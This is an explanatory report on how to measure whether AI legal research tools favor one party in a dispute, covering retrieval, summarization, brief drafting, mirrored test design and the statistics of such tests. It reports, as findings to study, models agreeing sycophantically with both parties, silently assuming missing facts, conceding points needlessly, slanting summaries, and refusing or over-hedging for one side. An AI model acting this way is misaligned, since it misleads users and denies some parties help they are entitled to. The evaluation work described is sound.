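# Measuring whether AI legal research tools favor one side of a dispute

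## What it means for a legal research tool to favor one side

AI legal research tools answer legal questions by searching a collection of cases, statutes and commentary and writing up what they find. Many also summarize documents and draft briefs, the written arguments that parties file in court. Lawyers are the main customers, but people without lawyers and some courts use AI for the same purposes. Use has spread fast. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

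An AI legal research tool has *side bias* if it systematically serves one kind of party better than the opposing party, after allowing for the merits. The *merits* are how strong each party's case is on the law and the facts, regardless of who argues it. The kinds of party might be prosecutors and defendants, landlords and tenants, or government agencies and the individuals who challenge them. Any tool will sometimes serve a party poorly, so side bias shows up only across many disputes. A user who sees one answer for one client has nothing to compare it with. Researchers have rarely measured side bias directly, and when they have, it was mostly in criminal law. The reasons to expect it in other areas of law are largely inferences from related problems.

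### From the question to the draft

In an invented dispute, a tenant moves out and asks for an $1,800 deposit back. The landlord keeps the money because of scratches on the floor and mails the required list of deductions on day 34, although the state's statute allows 30 days. The tenant relies on the deadline, while the landlord cites a decision of the state's supreme court that excuses a short delay when a tenant has left no forwarding address. This tenant sent an address, but only by text message.

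Suppose one of them asks a research tool who should get the money. Many commercial tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes as a two-step process. First, a retrieval system selects documents that seem relevant, often by turning the question and every document into lists of numbers and looking for close matches. Then a language model receives the question and the selected text and writes the answer. Newer products run this cycle several times. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, the company's tool analyzes the question, makes a plan, picks among the search aids in its Westlaw database, searches repeatedly, and delivers a report with citations and a log of the sources it consulted.

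One party can be at a disadvantage before the search begins because they don't know which facts to mention. The landlord's lawyer will mention the forwarding address, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know it matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises this problem for people who represent themselves. It cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing facts without saying so and went on to answer 41.1% of the time. If the tenant did leave an address but the model assumes otherwise, it will give the tenant a wrong and discouraging answer.

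The wording of a question also affects the results. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrieval systems on health questions and political news. Every system ranked the right medical answer lower when the question was in African American Language than when it was in White Mainstream English, and every system returned news articles that matched the political lean of the person asking. The tests did not cover law, but a question written from a landlord's point of view could plausibly return different cases than one written from a tenant's.

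A tool can also favor one side through the documents it searches. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool that searches public defenders' own past briefs, their internal documents and public directives. A prosecutor would find it much less useful, which is unobjectionable because the tool is openly for the defense. A general-purpose tool whose collection happened to hold mostly landlords' briefs would favor landlords in a similar way without disclosing it. Ideally, a tool would report when it cannot find the authority a party needs. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) examined what models do when the authority a court relied on is missing from the candidates, and found neither generative language models nor a class of probability-based decision models reliable on their own. Pairing the two halved the wrong citations of the strongest generative model tested.

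Ranking comes next. Magesh and colleagues point out that similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance, because a passage that closely matches the question may come from the wrong state or decade, or apply only under special conditions. In the deposit dispute, the statute will match almost any question that contains "deposit" and "30 days". The supreme court's decision might use only the phrase "substantial compliance" and so never appear in the results, which here would hurt the landlord.

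The order of the results can also sway the model that reads them. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models search small fictional collections of 19 to 29 short documents. The first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral. When the wrong document was placed above the right one, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers instead gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one model.

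In another of their experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, which is closer to what a lawyer does when starting a search with a theory of the case. The share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Luna found contrary evidence fell by 55.5 percentage points, while four Claude models found it about as often as they did without the suggestion. The experiment used puzzles about fictional people and places, so the size of any such effect in legal research is unknown.

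Summaries can also leave out facts. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two now-dated models summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court from the standpoint of different legal roles. Summaries for a party's attorney generally contained fewer of the facts in the decision than summaries for a judge or for nobody in particular. If a summary of the supreme court's decision in the deposit dispute omitted that the earlier tenant had left no address, the decision would seem to defeat the case of a tenant who had sent a text message.

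A tool that drafts briefs can favor one side through its research, and also through the arguments it proposes, concedes or drops. *A polished draft is not a legal argument* (Colbert, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters' Westlaw Brief Builder proposes arguments, the lawyer picks some of them, and AI agents research the authority for those. If the system proposed five arguments for a landlord but only two for a tenant, later research would not close the gap unless the tenant's lawyer thought of the missing arguments unaided. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation check would not catch these problems, because the cases in such a brief are real. Concessions like these amount to side bias only if they hurt one kind of party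 more often.

### Why a one-sided brief is no fault

In an adversarial system, each party's lawyer argues for that party, and a judge or jury decides after hearing both. A tenant's lawyer who asks for a brief wants one that favors the tenant. Under the official comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, an advocate must present the client's case "with persuasive force" and need not give a disinterested account of the law, on the assumption that the opposing party will present the other side.

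A tool can write forceful briefs for both the tenant and the landlord without favoring either, as long as it serves them equally well. The landlord's brief might cite better authorities and contain fewer mistakes, which is a difference in quality. The tool might warn the landlord about the weak point in the case but not warn the tenant about the corresponding one, which is a difference in candor. Or it might be less willing to help the tenant, and refuse, add excessive disclaimers, or urge a settlement that nobody asked about.

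To allow for the merits of a dispute, evaluators compare the help a tool gives each party with the help that party's case could support. Suppose experienced lawyers agree that the tenant has six useful authorities and the landlord has three. A tool that finds three for each looks even-handed by count, but it has found all of the landlord's authorities and only half of the tenant's.

A tool can also serve both sides badly. *CourtReasoner* (2025), a benchmark built from US court opinions, had models argue both sides of a dispute and found invalid arguments in more than 60% of the outputs of the leading models of the time. Magesh and colleagues found *legal hallucinations* in 17% to 33% of commercial tools' answers. These are false statements of law, including invented cases and real cases cited for claims they do not support. Overall error rates like these don't show whether a tool favors one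 side, because the errors could fall evenly or mostly on one party.

### Three effects that resemble side bias

In the deposit dispute, a tool with side bias would give the landlord's lawyer the statute, the supreme court's decision and a good argument about text messages, but give the tenant's lawyer only the statute. A similar gap would recur across many landlord-tenant disputes, whoever the parties are and however their lawyers phrase the request.

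*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. If a landlord writes that four days' delay surely doesn't matter, and the tenant writes that it surely settles the case, a sycophantic tool agrees with both. This gives neither an advantage over the other, though both may go to court overconfident. Cho and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from selecting facts to suit a legal role, which is what an attorney who requests a partisan summary wants. They worry that a model may infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant a summary that the user takes to be neutral, but they did not test this.

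An *order effect* is a change in the result caused only by which party or argument comes first. For example, suppose a mediator pastes letters from a tenant and a landlord into the tool and asks who should win. There is an order effect if the tool names whichever party's letter comes first.

A tool biased by race or gender treats people differently because of their race or gender, whatever their role in the dispute. For example, if a tenant submits the same request twice, signed once as Darnell and once as Connor, the tool might write a stronger letter for Connor. A landlord named Darnell would be at the same disadvantage.

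A tool can also favor one side even when sympathetic details about a party don't affect its output. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model ruled on appeals from criminal convictions, and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant made no significant difference to its rulings. But the model was more likely than students to uphold the conviction even when precedent pointed to reversal, which the study describes as a possible bias toward affirming. An experiment that varied only the defendant's personal story would have missed this tendency, which helps prosecutors.

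Any of these effects can turn into side bias. If the plaintiff's argument always comes before the defendant's in the file, an order effect helps the same side every time. If tenants in some city write in African American Language more often than their landlords do, a retriever with the weakness that Tang and colleagues found could serve tenants worse as a group. The cause still matters because the remedies differ. Running the question twice with the letters swapped will expose an order effect, but it won't fix a library that has too few tenants' cases.

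### When unequal results are legitimate

Some parties have better cases. If landlords in a state often miss the deadline by months, tenants there should win most deposit disputes, and a tool that predicts this is correct.

The law also treats the parties unequally on purpose. The *burden of proof* determines which party must convince the court of a point, and how firmly. Suppose the state's law makes the landlord prove that the scratches go beyond ordinary wear. If neither party took photographs, the landlord probably loses on that point, so the law justifies a tool telling the landlord to find evidence and the tenant to point out its absence. A *presumption* is something the court assumes until a party disproves it. For instance, a statute might presume that a landlord who misses the deadline has no right to keep the deposit.

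Criminal law has the highest burden of proof. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so the right verdict is always acquittal when the evidence is evenly balanced. A model that split such cases evenly between conviction and acquittal would look neutral but favor the prosecution.

Burdens of proof also shape the documents that tools work from. Cho and colleagues note that the facts in a Swiss judgment are those that nobody disputed or that the party with the burden proved, so a faithful summary will carry over that selection. Swiss prosecutors also have a professional duty to consider evidence in the accused's favor, while defense attorneys argue for the accused, and the researchers instructed the models accordingly. Another model then scored each summary from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what it left out compared with a neutral summary. Prosecutors' summaries scored 0.15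 points above judges' summaries, and defense attorneys' scored 0.48 points above. Because the researchers instructed the models to reflect these different duties, the gap is not a fault in the models.

### Equal help and an accurate forecast

Users may want equal help or accurate forecasts from a tool, and each implies a different standard of fairness. Equal help means that each party gets assistance as good as its case allows. Vendors market something close to this. Thomson Reuters' *Deep Research in CoCounsel Legal prepares you for all sides* promises detailed arguments on every side of an issue, though its intended customer is one party preparing for the other's attack. Under the forecasting standard, the tool should accurately predict what the court will do. If tenants in a given position win 30% of the time, the tool should put such a tenant's chances near 30%, whichever party asks.

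The standards can conflict. In Cho and colleagues' sample, the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and the respondent side won 64% of the private-law cases. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a case from that sample should lean toward the prosecution if it was criminal and the respondent if it was private-law. But if the same lean led a tool to write weaker briefs for the likely loser, the tool would fail the standard of equal help. Conversely, a tool that tells a tenant and a landlord in the same dispute, each in a confident memo, that they have a 65% chance of winning treats them alike, but at least one estimate must be wrong because the two chances add up to 130%.

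Past outcomes also reflect more than the merits. If most landlords in past deposit cases had lawyers and most tenants had none, the record understates what a tenant could win with good help. A forecast based on that record may be accurate as long as tenants still lack help. A tool that gave tenants worse briefs because of the forecast would help keep it accurate by making them more likely to lose.

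It makes sense to apply each standard to the output it suits. A party who asks for a brief should get as much help as the other side would, and a party deciding whether to settle needs a forecast of the outcome. Research memos are harder to evaluate because they usually both collect arguments and estimate the chances of success. An evaluator who scores only the memo as a whole cannot tell which standard it failed.

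### The duty to disclose adverse authority

Partisanship has a limit that affects research. *Adverse authority* is a case or statute that hurts the position of the party being helped. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) prohibits a lawyer from knowingly withholding from the court authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client, if the opposing lawyer has not disclosed it. When asked whether the same wording in its own rule covers decisions of lateral and lower courts, the North Carolina State Bar answered that it covers authority that is controlling for the particular tribunal. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's lawyer would have to raise the supreme court's decision if the landlord's lawyer overlooked it, but could then argue that a text message counts as a forwarding address.

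The duty to disclose adverse authority depends on whether the lawyer knows about it. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*, the rule apparently does not reach a lawyer who carelessly failed to find the case, although separate duties of competence and diligence call for a proper search. Knowledge is also hard to prove. In *State v. Tyler* (2001), an Alaska court could be confident that the lawyer knew about the leading case left out of the filing, because the same lawyer had been the attorney of record in it.

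A research tool affects what a lawyer knows. Suppose the landlord's lawyer asks for authority in the landlord's favor, and the tool leaves out a controlling decision that a text message is enough. The lawyer never learns of the decision, so the duty to disclose it never arises. A capable lawyer for the tenant will probably find it anyway, but a tenant without one may lose the deposit even though every sentence in the landlord's brief is true. If the tool instead omits an adverse decision when the tenant's lawyer uses it, that lawyer will be unprepared when the landlord cites the decision. Checking the citations the tool returns won't reveal either omission, so an evaluator has to start from a list of the authorities that each party should have seen.

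## How to design a test for side bias

A *mirrored test* gives a tool the same dispute twice, once for each party, and compares the two outputs. Researchers who study political bias do something similar with paired prompts. Legal disputes are harder to test this way because one party may have the stronger case, so much of the design work goes into distinguishing an advantage justified by the merits from one the tool created.

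### Running a mirrored test

The evaluator first collects disputes that either party could win. If the landlord in the deposit dispute had mailed the list of deductions on day 200, with no excuse, the tenant would win even with a poor brief, and the evaluator would learn little about the tool. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 disputes from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. They told it to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. The model also changed the names, because language models have almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. About 13,000 decisions since 1950 would meet their criteria, more than any test below requires. However,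 they left out a group of suits based on state law, so testing a tool for landlords and tenants would require a separate collection.

Evaluators can also invent disputes and check afterwards that they are contestable. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) did this with 500 criminal cases, which 20 models decided while playing various jurors. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the answers, and only three cases were unanimous. The models therefore disagreed with one another, but experienced lawyers might still have found some of the cases easy.

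The tool then writes for each party in a separate session, so that nothing carries over. The two requests should differ only in the name of the party. The Swiss summaries by Cho and colleagues show why. In private-law cases, the researchers gave the attorneys on both sides the same instructions, and o1's summaries averaged 717 words for plaintiffs and 706 for respondents. In criminal cases, only the defense attorney's instructions asked for a rebuttal of likely counterarguments, and the summaries averaged 670 words for the defense and 425 for the prosecution. If a mirrored test used unequal instructions like these, we couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the tool.

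If a tool searches a legal database, that database probably contains the decision from which the evaluator took the dispute. Changing the names will not stop a good search engine from finding the decision, which would supply ready-made arguments for the side that won. The evaluator can exclude the decision from the search, if the vendor allows it, or write new facts that raise the same legal question.

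Before anyone compares the briefs, the evaluator removes anything that identifies the tool, such as its name, standard disclaimers and usual layout. (Counting the disclaimers first is useful, because a tool may attach more of them to one side's briefs.) The briefs then go to a judge, either a lawyer or a language model told to decide the dispute (a *judge model*). The judge should see every pair in both orders. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, depending on the judge model. A random order prevents this order effect from helping one side on average, but using both orders also removes it from each dispute.

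Suttle and Lillis's design is the closest to a ready-made one. They had four *advocate models* (language models told to argue for one party) write arguments for both sides of 15 split appellate decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Judge models in 20 configurations then read the facts, the legal question and two opposing arguments, and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis wanted to measure *persuadability*, which is how far a judge model's decisions depend on who argued the case rather than on the case itself. Each trial therefore paired two different advocate models and assigned their sides at random, so any advantage of being on one side averaged out. A test for side bias has to measure that advantage, so the same tool has to write both briefs.

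In their design, the party that had won the real case was always listed first. A judge model that preferred this party might have agreed with the court or just favored whichever party came first, so they needed extra trials with the order reversed to investigate.

### What to score

A judge's decision is only one possible score. The others are cheaper and can reveal where in the tool's work a gap arises.

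| Score | What to count in the deposit dispute | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | How often a judge rules for the tenant when the tool wrote both briefs | The merits and the judge's own leanings also affect it |
| Authorities found | The share of each party's useful authorities that its brief cites | Lawyers must draw up the list beforehand |
| Adverse authority disclosed | Whether each brief addresses the other side's best authority | One party may have more to disclose |
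| Hedging | Warnings and qualifications in each brief | A weaker case deserves more of them |
| Refusals | Requests that the tool declines or answers with advice to settle | They may be too rare to compare |
| Length | Words in each brief | A longer brief may be worse |
| Errors | Invented or misdescribed authorities per citation | A brief with few citations has few chances to err |

Omissions are harder to count than errors, but Cho and colleagues offer a way to measure them. A model lists the facts in a court's decision, labels each one as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for a chosen party, and checks which of them appear in a summary. The score is the share of favorable facts included minus the share of unfavorable facts included. A summary with eight of the tenant's ten favorable facts and five of the ten unfavorable ones would score 0.3. The researchers scored summaries only from the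 standpoint of the defense in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private-law cases. A mirrored test should score each brief from the standpoint of the client it was written for.

People do not always agree on such labels. Three annotators with Swiss legal training judged whether summaries of ten of the cases favored the chosen party. Their agreement was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private-law cases, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results of a test that relies on one person's labels may therefore partly reflect that person's own judgment.

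The win rate reflects all the strengths and weaknesses of a brief, including those nobody thought to list, but it is only as reliable as the judge. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on choosing the better of two arguments on general debate topics. The best model scored 0.49 against human annotators on the same kind of scale. The arguments were not legal and stronger models exist, so the figure is only a reason to test a judge model before trusting it.

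A judge that cannot tell a good brief from a bad one will find no gap even when the tool is badly biased. To check the judge, an evaluator can spoil a brief on purpose, for example by deleting the tenant's best authority, and confirm that the tenant then wins less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that includes such positive controls and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes altering the dispute itself. Some changes should affect the outcome, such as adding facts that amount to self-defense, and others should not, such as changing the defendant's gender. In the deposit dispute, moving the mailing date from day 34 to day 29 should help the landlord, and renaming the tenant should help neither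 side. The paper's formula for changes that should affect the outcome counts any change in the decision as a success, so an evaluator should also check that the new decision is correct.

### Why the tool's own briefs are not enough

Suppose the tool writes both briefs in 400 disputes and the plaintiffs win 57%. To see what this figure contains, it helps to write down a model of the judge's decision. Ocampo and colleagues used a standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Extended to a legal dispute, the model becomes:

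logit P(plaintiff's argument wins in case i) = merits of case i + tool's side bias + judge's own bias + order effect

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. For example, a 57% chance has a logit of 0.28. Each term on the right is positive if it helps the plaintiff. The judge's own bias is a leaning toward one kind of party, regardless of who wrote the briefs. The order effect is positive when the plaintiff's brief comes first and negative by the same amount when it comes second, so averaging the logits for the two orders removes it.

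The other three terms remain, and the test measures only their sum. If all 400 disputes were alike, the 0.28 could come entirely from the merits, because the plaintiffs had slightly better cases. It could also come from side bias in perfectly balanced disputes, or from a judge who favors plaintiffs reading a neutral tool's briefs. Adding any amount to the tool's bias and subtracting the same amount from the merits of every case leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so collecting 40,000 disputes instead of 400 would only measure the sum more precisely.

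### Separating the tool's bias from the merits

The most informative remedy is to have lawyers write briefs for both parties in the same disputes and give them to the same judge. The merits and the judge's bias are then the same for both sets of briefs, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts the logit for the lawyers' briefs from the logit for the tool's. If plaintiffs win 52% of the disputes with lawyer-written briefs, the logit is 0.08. That is 0.20 lower than the logit for the tool's briefs, so the estimated side bias is 0.20, which means the tool multiplies the plaintiff's odds of winning by about 1.22. With real data, the evaluator should fit the model to individual cases, because the logit of an average win rate is not the average of the cases' logits.

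This works only if the lawyers served both sides equally well. Briefs from court files are risky because landlords may have hired better lawyers than tenants did. Commissioning new briefs and assigning the lawyers to sides at random would be safer. Any bias the judge model has toward one side must also be the same for each kind of brief. That condition would fail if, for instance, the model gave higher scores for polished prose only when it came from a plaintiff.

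With lawyer-written briefs, the evaluator can also match the tool's brief for the tenant against a lawyer's brief for the landlord, and then do the reverse. If the tenant does as well with the tool's brief as with a lawyer's, but the landlord does worse, the problem is in the tool's briefs for the landlord. The vendor then knows to improve those briefs rather than restrain the ones for the tenant.

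One way to find the starting point without paying lawyers is to ask the judge to decide on the facts alone, with no briefs. Suttle and Lillis did this in a supplementary experiment, but rejected it as the baseline for their main measure because the parties' arguments matter so much in legal settings. It could also make a test for side bias misleading. Suppose the tenant's best argument is a subtle one about text messages, which the judge misses when reading only the facts. A tool that finds the argument would then appear to favor tenants, although it only gave them what their case deserved.

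Comparing the tool with a second tool is cheaper still. The merits and the judge's bias again cancel out, but the comparison measures only the difference between the two tools' biases. If one adds 0.30 to the plaintiff's logit and the other adds 0.10, the result is 0.20. If both add 0.30, the result is zero, and two biased tools look fair. Tools could plausibly share a bias, since developers train models on similar material. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the court on only 46% to 54%. The researchers suggest similar training as one explanation. Another possible explanation is that the short summaries made one side of each dispute look stronger. Lawyers who worked from the same summaries would be subject to the same effect, so it would cancel out in a comparison with their briefs, but not in a test of the tool alone.

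Using split appellate decisions does not remove the need for a comparison, because plaintiffs would not necessarily win 50% of them. A dissent is good evidence that a particular case was close, but weaker evidence that plaintiffs as a group should win half of such cases. For example, appeals courts defer to the lower court on some questions, which helps whoever won there. Even if the merits favored neither side on average, the judge's own bias would remain in the result.

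In some disputes, either party can sue first, so the evaluator can swap plaintiff and defendant while keeping the merits the same. For example, a patent owner can sue a company for infringement, or the company can sue first and ask the court to declare that it does not infringe. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Mirowski Family Ventures, LLC*, the US Supreme Court held that the patent owner must still prove infringement when the company that sues holds a license from the owner. In these suits, swapping the roles does not move the burden of proof. The evaluator can therefore write each dispute in both forms and have the tool argue both sides of each form. If patent owners win 60% of the time as plaintiffs and 50% as defendants, something in the tool or the judge favors plaintiffs.

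Swapping the roles rules out the possibility that plaintiffs simply had better cases, which is a serious problem in court records. *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases* (Moore, 2000) found that patent owners won 68% of jury trials when they had sued for infringement but only 38% when the other side had sued for a declaration. Those were different disputes, and companies with strong defenses may have been most willing to sue first. Swapping the roles can't reveal a bias toward patent owners, because that bias would raise their win rate equally in both forms of the case. It also can't separate the tool's bias from the judge's, so lawyer-written briefs are still necessary.

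### How many disputes a test needs

In the running example, plaintiffs won 57% of 400 disputes with tool-written briefs and 52% with lawyer-written ones. The 5-point gap could be luck. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of disputes to the next, is:

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 400 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

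A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2 to +12 points. The data are compatible with a tool that slightly favors defendants, strongly favors plaintiffs, or favors neither.

The evaluator should therefore work out the necessary number of disputes in advance. This requires choosing the smallest gap worth finding and the *power*, which is the chance that the test will detect a gap of that size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of disputes in each arm (tool-written and lawyer-written) is roughly:

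(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many disputes, because the formula squares the gap. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates such calculations and can use simulation when the two sets of results are related.

If the evaluator assumes that the disputes should split evenly, a single arm is enough, and detecting a 55% win rate against 50% takes about 783 disputes. The smaller sample is justified only if that assumption is correct. In the example, the interval around the tool's 57% is about 52% to 62%, which excludes 50%, so an evaluator using one arm would conclude that the tool favors plaintiffs. However, the lawyers' 52% suggests that part of the excess over 50% is not due to the tool.

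Pairing by case is a better way to reduce the number of disputes needed. The evaluator uses the same disputes in both arms and counts how often the winner changes when the tool's briefs replace the lawyers'. Suppose this happens in 60 of the 400 disputes, 40 times in the plaintiff's favor and 20 times in the defendant's. The plaintiff's net gain is still 20 disputes, or 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval now runs from about +1 to +9 points and excludes zero. The other 340 disputes, in which the same party won both times, no longer add noise. If winners changed at these rates, about 470 disputes would give 80% power. If the winner changed in half of all disputes, pairing would barely help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever possible and calls the reduction in variance "free" because it comes from analyzing the same data differently.

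Finding no significant gap does not show that a tool is fair. To show that, the evaluator should decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, such as those under 3 points in either direction, and call the tool even-handed only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within those bounds. With independent samples and win rates near 50%, this would take over 2,100 disputes per arm, even if the measured gap were exactly zero.

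Testing many scores increases the risk of finding bias where there is none. Seven scores and five kinds of dispute give 35 comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false positive, one or two will look significant by chance when the tool is fair. *evalci* corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### Why repeated runs cannot replace more disputes

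Evaluators may be tempted to run a few disputes many times, because rerunning a model is easier than finding good disputes. Repetition does address a real problem, since a model's answer in a hard case can depend partly on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models each of their 500 questions 20 times, with settings meant to make the answers as consistent as possible. Claude 3.5 still gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

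But repetition reduces only one of two sources of noise. According to Miller, the variance of an average score is:

(variance between cases + variance within a case / number of runs per case) / number of cases

Suppose that the plaintiff's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across disputes. Miller shows that the variance between cases is then 1/12 and the variance within a case averages 1/6. Under the formula, running 40 disputes ten times each is as precise as running 100 disputes once, even though it produces 400 decisions. Unlimited runs of the same 40 disputes would only match the precision of 120 disputes run once, because repeating them doesn't show how the tool would do on other disputes. Treating all 400 decisions as independent would give a standard error half its true size.

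Suttle and Lillis collected about 24,000 decisions on 15 disputes. This dataset suits a comparison of advocate models, each of which argued both sides. But a test of whether a tool favors plaintiffs in general would still have a sample of only 15 disputes.

The same mistake can happen without repeated runs. If the 400 disputes come from only 20 statutes, disputes under the same statute share its quirks and are not fully independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups, and found that they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

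Once the disputes are paired, it is worth running each one more than once. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variation between repeated answers usually exceeded the variation from the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing alone reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. In a mirrored test, the evaluator should ask the tool for new briefs each time, because rerunning the judge on the same two briefs averages out the judge's inconsistency but not the tool's.

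Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, is a poor substitute for averaging repeated runs of each case. Miller advises against it unless the lower setting is the one being studied. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behavior, and it can turn variation that averaging would remove into differences between cases that remain however many times each case is run.

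### Why court win rates do not measure the merits

Comparing the test results with how often plaintiffs win in court would be an easier way to allow for the merits, but it could mislead. Most parties who can agree on what a case is worth settle it, so the disputes that reach trial are unusual. If tenants won 40% of deposit trials last year and win 57% of the test disputes with the tool's briefs, the 17-point difference would not necessarily mean that the tool favors tenants.

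Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built the best-known model of this selection. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain how it works. Every dispute has a place on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the conduct falls on the wrong side of the standard. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of the dispute with some error, and from that estimate works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if:

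plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / amount at stake

Both parties estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the costs are for both sides combined. In the deposit dispute, suppose a trial would cost the tenant and the landlord $450 more in total than a settlement. With $1,800 at stake, they will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

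The parties' estimates differ widely mainly in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in which the two parties place a dispute one standard deviation of error apart. If the plaintiff places it exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance that the plaintiff will win, and the defendant estimates 16%. With that 34-point difference, the deposit dispute would go to trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations to the defendant's side, the estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, only disputes very near the standard reach trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the legal standard is, if both parties have the same amount at stake. A 50% win rate at trial could therefore come from a body of disputes in which tenants were nearly always right.

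The prediction of 50% has not held up well. Priest and Klein assume that both parties are equally well informed, but in later models one party knows more than the other. For example, a landlord who knows the list went out late will accept a settlement that an innocent landlord would refuse. The landlords who go to trial therefore have better cases, and tenants win less often than they would if every dispute were tried. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible with this kind of unequal information. Gelbach (2016) found the same for a generalized version of Priest and Klein's model.

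The prediction also applies only as the settlement rate approaches 100%, and real courts are far from that. Priest and Klein took a trial rate of 1% to mean that 99% of cases settled, but judges decide many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or less elsewhere. Nearly all studies of tried cases find win rates other than 50%, although unequal stakes could explain some of this. For example, a doctor accused of malpractice may risk losing a reputation as well as money, and so fight only the cases where the defense is strongest.

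The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has much better support. Klerman and Lee cite a study of malpractice claims by Studdert and Mello, in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and litigated claims. Only 10% of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of the defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. Trials overrepresented weak claims in the malpractice study and strong claims in the medieval cases, so no standard correction will turn a trial win rate into a measure of the merits. However, a study of contingent-fee cases in New York, co-written by Klerman and Lee, found little or no selection.

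Priest and Klein even argued that win rates at trial can't support any conclusions about the law or the quality of cases. Klerman and Lee disagree because selection is usually only partial. For example, plaintiffs in employment discrimination suits won less often during recessions, when workers who can't find new jobs are likely to bring weaker claims. Changes in win rates over time, or differences between judges, can therefore be informative even though the level is not. In the tenant example, the 40% win rate from last year's trials is little help in determining how many of the test disputes tenants should win.

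Selection also affects which disputes appear in a mirrored test. A split appellate decision comes from a case that the parties did not settle, the loser appealed, and the judges disagreed about. Comparing the tool's briefs with lawyers' briefs on the same cases still measures side bias in those cases, because the merits are the same for both, however unusual the cases are. But testing whether the tool treats tenants and landlords the same way in routine deposit disputes requires a sample of routine disputes, since most of them never reach an appeals court.

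## Experiments in which a model writes for each side

A mirrored test needs two outputs that differ only in the party they serve. Researchers have had models write charging memos, case summaries and political arguments for opposing sides, but in most of these experiments something else also differed. The largest of the experiments concerns criminal law.

### Memos for prosecutors and defense attorneys

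In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 memos about people arrested for minor crimes. They were looking for racial bias but found that the model tended to favor prosecution whatever the suspect's race, even when the user was a defense attorney.

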